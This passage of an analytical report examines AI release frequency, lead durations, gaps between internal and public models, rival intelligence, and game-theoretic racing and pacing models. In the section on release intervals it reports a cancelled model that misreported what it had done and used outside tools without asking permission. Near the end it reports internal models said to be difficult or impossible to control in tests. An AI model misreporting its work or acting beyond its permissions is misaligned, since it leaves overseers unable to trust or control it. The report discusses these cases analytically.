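| Own record on a benchmark, median (Dave and colleagues) | 2023–2026 | 78 | 88 | xAI 92, Google 109, Meta 145 |

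The last row covers a longer and partly slower period, so it probably overstates the gaps of late 2026. It also depends on which models were tested, and Meta's figure rests on only nine of the 20 benchmarks. Still, rivals can judge a developer's progress better from a new record than from a new version number. With 78 to 88 days between records, the latest one would be about six weeks old on average.

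The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted eight flagship releases from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the 265 days to 22 September 2026. That is an average of one every 33 days for Anthropic and one every 44 days for OpenAI. It calculated that Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. Yet Opus releases hardly sped up, and the last two gaps between them were 57 and 60 days. Much of the increase came from Anthropic selling more kinds of model, such as Fable and Sonnet, alongside Opus.

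Tiers matter even more at Google. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, but its newest general Pro model at the end of that month was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February. Google was releasing Gemini models frequently across all tiers, but had gone seven months without a new general Pro model.

The lists also disagree. Segreto and SwiftAlerts wrote in mid-2026 that Meta had not released a frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025. But Epoch AI gives Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, a score of 154.6 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The leading model at the time scored 157.9.

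Developers can release models more often without setting records more often. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, counted every public language model from ten developers. The gap between models fell from 17.4 days in 2023 to 4.3 in 2025, and 2026 was on course for even more releases. But the average gap between models that took the outright lead on one benchmark index, measured over the last five, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

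Segreto adds that part of the speed-up can happen only once. Developers used to save their improvements for a big annual model and now release them in smaller pieces. This shortens the interval between releases, and so the release lag, without speeding up research.

### More frequent readings can look like faster progress

Suppose the best model inside the industry improves by a steady 12 points a year. If a new leader comes out every six months, the best public model is on average three points behind it. If the interval shortens to two months, the best public model is on average one point behind. Public capability therefore gains an extra two points during the change, and anyone fitting a trend to it would see an acceleration even though the best internal model kept improving at the same rate.

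Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses this problem by preparing its data in four ways. The first includes only models that beat all earlier ones, and the second includes only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third records the best available score on every day, which leaves flat stretches between releases. The fourth draws a straight line between successive leaders, so that steady progress looks steady however often models are released. Progress sped up on three of the four capability measures, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and this acceleration appeared in all four versions of the data. Shorter intervals between releases alone therefore don't explain the faster progress that rivals see.

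The bias could still mislead a developer that projects a trend from a rival's last few models. The developer would mistake a change in packaging for a burst of growth, and strong reactions to projected growth can destabilize a race, as the previous section showed.

The progress in a single release is also hard to measure. On Epoch AI's index, the leading score rose by 11.3 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, in six steps of about 1.9 points each. At that pace, a score that is 22 days old (half of OpenAI's 44-day gap) is out of date by about one point. The uncertainty range around a typical score is about ten points wide, so measurement error is a bigger problem than the score's age.

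### How long a model stays on top

Press reports often illustrate the intensity of the race by how briefly models lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* used Epoch AI's index to report that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and the longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

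However, Epoch AI was counting models, and a developer's new model often replaces one of its own in the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it. OpenAI took the lead again with o3-pro in June 2025 and held it for 161 days, through the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Google led for 23 days, until GPT-5.2 Pro put OpenAI back in front. OpenAI then kept the lead on Epoch AI's scores until at least June 2026. Over that year, the leading model changed seven times, but the leading developer changed only twice.

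Even those two changes came by narrow margins. GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by 1.3 points, well within the scores' uncertainty. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead, 161 to 160. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models, and its later table shows GPT-5.5 Pro ahead again by 0.3 points.

Other rankings give different figures. Tunguz (2026), an investor, put the average frontier model's time on top at 41 days in July 2026. Aigazine reported about 35 days on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Models can have short leads even when developers don't react to each other. If two equally fast developers each release a model every 60 days and their releases happen to alternate evenly, every model leads for 30 days.

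### Gemini 3, the code red and GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 is the best-documented candidate for a release made in response to a rival. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Two weeks later Altman declared the code red, and on 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

OpenAI denied that the model was a direct response. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters that the code red helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Simo said OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Executives said outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, and Kahn concluded that OpenAI must have completed it before the code red.

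A company has an obvious reason to deny that a rival scared it, but the timeline supports Simo on the main point, because nobody trains and tests a frontier model from scratch in 23 days. OpenAI could still have reacted to Gemini 3 in its choice of release date or in how it used staff and chips. Simo confirmed one such reaction, that the code red had shifted more resources to ChatGPT.

A gap of 23 days is unremarkable for a company that releases as often as OpenAI, which averaged 52 days between releases in 2025. If OpenAI released exactly every 52 days, regardless of what Google did, a release would fall in the 23 days after a randomly chosen date 44% of the time.

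The gaps between releases are weak evidence that OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward. GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1, and the next main model, GPT-5.3 Codex, followed 56 days later. OpenAI would have produced this pattern if it had planned a release every 42 days and released GPT-5.2 two weeks early. But GPT-5.4 came only 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex, with no code red on record to explain the short gap.

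### Telling reaction from coincidence

A similar sequence began on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI came close to the American frontier with its model Kimi K3. Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which topped the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, mentions speculation that American developers keep trained models in reserve for such moments, but notes that no public evidence confirms it.

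Opus 5 came out on 24 July, 57 days after its predecessor, which was also the average gap between Opus releases that year. This suggests that it was released on schedule rather than in reaction to a rival. But it could just as well have been an answer to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) dates to 9 July. A flagship comes out somewhere in the industry every eight days, so almost any release closely follows a rival's.

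Clusters of releases can also have a common cause. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models on Tuesday, Meta and Google released models on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. According to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), Altman told CNBC that everyone was iterating faster and that part of the reason for the rush was that people were back from their summer holidays. OpenAI described Astra as the result of years of research, so the model can't have been developed in response to Tuesday's updates, though its release date could have been chosen in response to them.

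A proper test of whether developers react to rivals' releases would compare how likely a developer is to release in the two weeks after a strong rival model with how likely it is at other times. It would have to control for the time since the developer's own last release, and for holidays, conferences and other dates that affect every developer's timing. Weak rival models are a useful comparison, since a developer has little reason to respond to them. Another is to compare the two weeks after a rival's release with the two weeks before, which should contain equally many releases if shared dates explain the timing, but fewer if developers are reacting. This second comparison isn't decisive, because a developer that hears of a rival's plans may hurry to release first.

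Such a test needs more cases than are on record. If OpenAI releases a model every 44 days on average, about three of its releases would fall by chance within the two-week periods following ten strong rival models. If a rival's success doubled OpenAI's release rate, the expected number would be about six, but chance alone would produce six or more about one time in ten.

Internal release schedules would help far more than statistics. If OpenAI's planning documents showed that until late November, GPT-5.2 was scheduled for January, that one case would be convincing. The same records could show whether the company skipped tests or features to meet the new date, which matters more for safety than the date.

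### What lengthens the interval

Competition gives developers reasons to release quickly. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that developers are competing for shares of customers' budgets and want to show that they innovate at least as fast as their rivals. Safety concerns can still stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that the model could do more than its predecessors without human help but had become worse in two respects: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not reliable enough to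 release.

The cancellation barely affects a count of releases, because OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, on 29 September, the day after the Journal's report. It did leave GPT-6 Astra in the top tier for longer than planned. A cancelled release also does not imply less effort. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable. In the terms of the stepwise models, h rose for rivals trying to gauge OpenAI's frontier, while x may not have changed.

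Government checks, which were being proposed that summer, could also lengthen the interval. On 19 August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the state of the race to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, and pointed to a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. The crowded first week of September came two weeks later, so a quiet month is poor evidence of a slowdown.

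A shortage of chips can hold up a developer that wants to move faster. Serving customers may also take up chips that it would use to train its next model. Taboga notes that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, about six months apart. Suppose it lost access to many of its chips and the gap between releases doubled to a year.

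A one-year interval is long enough for the lead to alternate in both stepwise models, but those models assume that both developers release equally rarely. Moonshot would still see new American models every month or two. Its rivals' information from its latest major release would be six months old on average, and its information about them would be about one month old. The round trip would therefore be seven months, which is shorter than the roughly ten months at which the lead starts to alternate in the worked case with fixed delays and prompt restraint. Moonshot also released three smaller models between K2 and K3, and if it kept doing so, its rivals would have more recent information than major versions alone would give them.

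## What developers and governments know about rivals, and how late

Between releases, developers and governments can learn about a rival from its documents, its former staff, journalists, stock-market filings, satellite images and outside testers. Some of this information arrives within days and some takes months, and the fastest sources are not always the most accurate.

The information lag can be shorter than the gap in capability. A Chinese developer whose models are seven months behind OpenAI's can still test OpenAI's newest model on the day it comes out.

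### Released models and the documents around them

A released model is the most direct evidence of what a rival can do. Some developers are also customers of their rivals. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) mentions reports that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Anthropic's Claude.

Access to a model doesn't guarantee a precise measurement of its capabilities. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The length of tasks that models could complete about half the time had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the interval covers about two years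 of progress. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long a person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Developers publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model, and Anthropic also issues periodic Risk Reports. These can cover matters that no customer can test, such as unreleased models or the speed of internal research, but the developer controls the wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it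 plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was consistent with an estimate just below two, but a rival could easily have taken it to mean 1.5.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports other published figures for the speed-up: 1.5 or more in the September system card for Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the one for a Haiku model. By early November, METR's estimate was 1.9, partly because it included newer internal models.

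### Staff, leaks and filings

People who change employer take knowledge with them, current up to their last day at work. California, where most American frontier developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, although trade-secret law still limits what they may pass on. The more people know something, the sooner one of them is likely to leave for a rival. Suppose 50 people know about a new training method and each has a 10% chance per year of leaving for a rival. Five would leave in an average year, so the first departure would come after about ten weeks. If 1,000 people knew, it would come after about four days. A widely known fact, such as how good the latest internal model is, should therefore spread faster than the details of how a small team built it.

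Leaks to journalists can reveal a model's existence long before its release, but they rarely include measurements. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models as "far more powerful" than the public ones. A rival can't tell from that description how many months behind it is. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk than contented ones.

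Companies sometimes reveal internal models themselves. On 8 September 2026, days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that a "significantly more capable" model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Accidents can also reveal internal models. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. In each case, outsiders learn that a model can do at least one remarkable thing, but not how long it has existed or how well it does other work.

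Companies are more careful in securities filings, because investors can sue over misleading statements. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under its policy, the threshold is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. If Cotra is right, a rival who relied on the filing would have learned of the acceleration late, though perhaps only by weeks or months.

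### Data centers are easier to observe than models

Anyone can buy satellite images of a building site, and utilities and local authorities publish many of the permits. At Amazon's New Carlisle site, land clearing was visible 16 months before the first buildings began operating, so rivals could learn about that compute well before Anthropic could use it. By contrast, a new model can run on existing chips, and training it requires no new permit.

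Observers who rely on the images have to infer the number of chips from a site's power supply and cooling, and can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the work midway.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. A rival that tracked only the company's data centers could therefore have estimated its compute correctly and still underestimated how quickly its models were improving.

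### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside evaluator can see much more than a rival can if the developer cooperates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed example. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so its evidence about them came from Anthropic's records and staff.

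METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. The index uses a statistical method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, even if no model has a score on every benchmark. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 until then. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

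The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

Based on all the team's evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their rough, subjective estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but they thought other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025.

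This conclusion depends heavily on internal models. Mowshowitz argues that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest class of model, with the same pace of progress before and after. The internal models' scores rule out that explanation, but they still allow a mixture. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress about 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before also fits well. A rival watching only releases might therefore have mistaken a lasting acceleration for a one-time jump.

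Readers can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's conclusion presumably reflects that evidence, so it deserves more weight than the index alone would support. But METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

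Outside reviews also take time. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found the evidence inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

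### Government access before release

Governments can request or demand access to developers' models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would see top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

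Thirty days before release is not very early. If a company's staff start using a model two months before release, the government first sees it a month after they do. The framework also covers only models on their way to release, so a developer that kept a model for internal use might never have to show it.

The government doesn't necessarily share what it learns. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not even disclose information about the framework. The US government may thus know about an American model before the developer's rivals do, while the Chinese government has to wait for the release or find out another way.

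Checks that delay a release can also lengthen the lag for outsiders. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) cites Fable and GPT-5.6, along with Anthropic's own decision to keep Mythos from the public for more than four months. If a developer continues its research at full speed during the delay, the gap between its internal and public models grows.

### Measuring the internal–released gap

METR's chart of AECI scores plots each internal model on the date when most Anthropic employees could first use it. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (2026) uses the chart to compare Anthropic's best internal and best public models on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks when Fable was unavailable. The lowest variant of the calculation gave 4.5.

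How many months this represents depends on the pace of progress. If capability rises by v points a year, a gap of m months is worth vm/12 points. The trend in METR's chart is about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading. Dividing by METR's 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. Then:

- At the earlier pace, a two-month gap was worth about 2.5 points.
- At the 2026 pace, a two-month gap is worth about 4.8 points.
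- Brinton's 5 points equal about four months of progress at the earlier pace, but only about nine weeks at the 2026 pace.

A developer could release its models sooner and still see the gap between its public models and its real capability widen. If its release delay shrank from three months to two while progress sped up from 15 to 29 points a year, the gap would grow from 3.8 points to 4.8.

The nine-week estimate is uncertain. If progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, 5 points would take about three months, and if it were three times as fast, about six weeks. The scores also have measurement error, which spans about ten points for a typical model on Epoch AI's public index. Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a technical note on the method.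 Five points may therefore represent a different amount of progress on each index.

Brinton's average already includes the release lag, which is the time that public models spend aging between releases. The average leaves out any period when only a small team could use a new model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar distinction in a chart that marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release.

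The gap was sometimes much smaller. Two internal checkpoints in METR's chart have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, a difference that dprkay equates with three weeks of progress. An average over many benchmarks could still hide a larger lead in AI research, the skill that helps a developer build its next model.

The two readings of the chart are compatible because Anthropic sometimes released a model close to its internal best and at other times, as with Mythos, withheld a much stronger one for months. A few weeks to about three months seems a reasonable estimate of Anthropic's gap for 2026 as a whole. That is shorter than the five-month lag at which the lead starts to alternate in the worked case with prompt restraint. No comparable public series exists for OpenAI or Google.

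### Whether the gap is widening

METR's data stop before the events Mills described on 24 November. The sources said many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

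OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither company disputed in its reply that stronger models exist. The account suggests that the gap had grown since September, but employees' impressions aren't enough to measure the increase.

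Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen further, both in capability and in months. The arithmetic above implies that the capability gap will grow as long as progress keeps accelerating and delays don't shrink in proportion. Whether the delays grow depends on incentives. Before releasing a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model in skills that its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model. Patel adds that each release might provoke a political reaction if it threatened more jobs, and that a leading company may care more about reaching superintelligence first than about another few months of sales.

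Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said that before its general release, Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage, and that productivity had risen so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. Liberty raises the possibility that a developer could keep renewing such an advantage if each private model helps it build the next one before rivals catch up.

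OpenAI released Astra anyway. Customers can switch to a rival's better model, and revenue from released models helps pay for research compute. These pressures are strongest when the leader's advantage is small, so Patel's argument is more convincing for a developer that is far ahead, or that has enough money to give up sales, than for two closely matched companies. Frequent releases don't settle the question, because a company that releases a model every month could still be releasing models its staff have used for half a year.

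### China and open models

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China usually compare released models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. DeepSeek put its V4 model, released in April, three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Both estimates predate Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the American frontier in July.

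The gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones is also a rough measure of how far Chinese models trail, because the best open models are mostly Chinese. One way to measure it is to choose a series of scores on a benchmark, note when a closed model first reached each one, and count the months until an open model did. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, which gives a gap of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, this method gave a gap of four to six months on public tests in the first half of 2026, and eight to ten months on private ones. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

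Public benchmark questions are online, so they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also train models on similar tasks. If developers of open models do this more, public scores will overstate their models' abilities. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, to keep their questions secret. Faulty hosting can lower a model's score, which may explain part of the difference between public and private results. The true gap may lie between the two estimates. It could also be larger than either on everyday work, since the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

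The method counts only gaps that an open model has closed. If closed models reached a new level a year ago and no open model has matched it, that year doesn't appear in the figures yet.

On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. The benchmark's organizers had found about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5. An analyst who compared CAISI's figure for DeepSeek with the organizers' figures for the American models, rather than CAISI's own, would overstate the gap by about six points.

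None of these estimates includes unreleased models. If American companies' best internal models are two months ahead of their public ones, and a Chinese developer releases its models as soon as they are ready, a public gap of seven months means a real gap of nine. If the Chinese developer also holds models back for two months, the real gap is seven. Outsiders know much less about release delays at Chinese companies than at American ones, so they can't be sure whether the real gap is larger or smaller than the public one.

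Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, also makes the comparison harder. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A model trained on such material can do well on tasks like those in the copied exchanges and worse on others. Its scores are also weak evidence of whether its developer could have reached the same level alone.

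Something similar may have happened inside Anthropic. By dprkay's estimate, the scores of recent Opus models rose by about 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line, perhaps because Anthropic could train Opus on outputs from Mythos. If so, the smaller Opus models were catching up with Mythos, and their faster gains can't continue once they reach its level. The same limit applies to a rival company, but it can copy only the models it has access to. If American developers kept their best models internal, a Chinese developer that relied on distillation would fall further behind, even if its own research was as good as before.

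## How late or uncertain knowledge changes the decision to race

The racers in Richardson's model follow a fixed rule, but a developer that plans ahead can consider whether its rival would match a slowdown and how soon it would find out if the rival cheated. Economists study such choices by looking for equilibria, which are sets of plans in which no player would gain by changing only its own.

### Racing and pacing as equilibria

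Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximizing firms would pace themselves without government help. Several AI companies' leaders endorsed that idea in September 2026. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and one unit of capability is what a firm gains from a year of racing. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed v, below 1, whatever the firms do. When the better model is above the threshold, both firms face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms run no risk if they advance together along the threshold at speed v.

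Development costs nothing in this model. Until a disaster occurs, firm A's yearly profit is proportional to e^(αA − βB), where A and B are the two firms' capabilities and α is larger than β. Progress by A therefore raises its profit more than equal progress by B lowers it. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Take some invented numbers: v = 0.5, α = 0.6, β = 0.5 and r = 0.2. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at α − β, or 10% a year. If both pace, it grows at half that rate. Let the hazard be a constant H per year whenever the frontier is above the threshold. For firms that start level on the threshold, the two courses are then worth, in years of current profit:

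- racing forever: 1/(r − (α − β) + H)
- pacing forever: 1/(r − v(α − β))

With H at 10% a year, racing is worth 5 and pacing 6.67. Which of them is an equilibrium depends on two cutoffs.

| Hazard | Equilibria | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − v)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 5% a year |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 5% to 30% |
| Above (1 − v)α | Pacing only | Above 30% |

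Below the lower cutoff, racing is worth more to a firm than pacing, even after allowing for the risk. A firm that starts level with its rivals can always get the value of racing by going at full speed, because no rival can then overtake it.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. If B races, B's models determine the risk, so A would give up profit by slowing down without making anyone safer. A firm with a lead, however, controls the frontier. Slowing to v costs it (1 − v)α, or 30% a year, in profit growth. If the hazard exceeds that, the leader slows down even if it expects B to keep racing, and "always race" is no longer an equilibrium.

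Fudenberg and Koh also let the hazard grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A single "effective hazard" then replaces H. Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms favor pacing.

Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. Once they are level, both pause until safety catches up with the frontier, unless that would take too long. In the example with a 10% hazard, they would wait up to 2.3 years. If the wait would be longer, they keep racing, so a long enough race can rule out pacing.

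Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar division with a simpler game in which two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. If the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risk, they accelerate. If the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still accelerate. Because the game is played only once, neither country can hold the other to a bargain by threatening to respond. An information lag also weakens this threat, and a longer lag weakens it more.

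### Why a hidden lead makes pacing harder

In the version with a lag, a firm deploys each internal model τ years after building it. The rival sees the model only when it is deployed, and the model brings no profit or risk before then. The threat of racing sustains pacing. Each firm develops at speed v as long as everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing. If it sees anything inconsistent, it races from then on.

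Suppose the lag is one year and A breaks the arrangement.

1. In the first year A develops at full speed in secret. Its public models are the ones it built while pacing, so B continues to pace.
2. At the start of the second year A deploys the first model from its sprint. B notices and starts racing, but for another year B's public models are still the ones it built while pacing.
3. From the third year both firms' public models advance at full speed. A stays half a unit ahead, because B can't go faster than 1.

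In general, the lasting lead is τ(1 − v). It takes 2τ to build up in public, the same round-trip delay as in the race with delayed reactions. With a one-year lag, A's later profits are 28% higher than in a level race, for as long as no disaster occurs.

A firm that considers cheating compares this gain with the value of pacing. Counting from the day when its first secret model comes out, cheating is worth

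(1 − e^(−pτ))/p + e^(−pτ)/q

where p = r − α + βv + H and q = r − α + β + H. The first term covers the period before B's response reaches the market, and the second covers everything after it. In the example with a 10% hazard, cheating is worth 5.3 with a three-month lag, 6.3 with a one-year lag and 7.6 with a two-year lag. Pacing is worth 6.67, so it holds only if the lag is no longer than about 15 months.

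The limit rises with the hazard, from about eight months at 7.5% a year to four and a half years at 20%. Below 5%, no lag is short enough for pacing to be an equilibrium, and above 30% it is one whatever the lag. Anthropic's measured gap is well under these limits, but because the profit figures are invented, this is not evidence that an agreement among AI companies would hold.

Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so even if faster disclosure makes pacing possible, the firms still have to coordinate on it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

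Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal for AI. First, it assumes that AI systems have no effect until they are deployed. In practice, developers use undeployed systems for research, so a secret lead could keep growing after the rival starts to race, which would make cheating more attractive. Undeployed systems can also cause accidents, which would make cheating less attractive but would expose the rival to a risk it doesn't know about. Second, the model assumes that each firm eventually learns its rival's exact capability. Even METR, with inside access, could estimate Anthropic's pace only roughly. A firm that raced at the first sign of cheating would often be reacting to measurement error, while a more tolerant firm would let some real cheating go unanswered.

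### Waiting for the other firm to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) ties the information lag directly to overshoot. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good, and there is a risk of disaster only while at least one is advancing. The ceiling is the point where the growth in a firm's profit from going further no longer makes up for that risk. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

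When news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the firms can pass the ceiling for two reasons. The second firm keeps going until it hears that the first has stopped. Each firm would also rather stop second, because the first to stop falls behind, so both may delay stopping. If news is fast enough, and under some conditions on profits and risk, the expected overshoot is at most the average delay plus a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to that delay. If news is too slow, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. In one example with a hazard of 1 per unit of time, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units.

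A shorter delay can also do harm if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. It could stop on a common date and hope its rival does the same, or keep racing until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped. When news travels fast, a firm loses little by waiting for confirmation. In an example where each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational rather than the type that never stops, stopping together is an equilibrium when the average delay is more than 2.3 units. With delays between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first is worth the risk because a rational rival would follow quickly.

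### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

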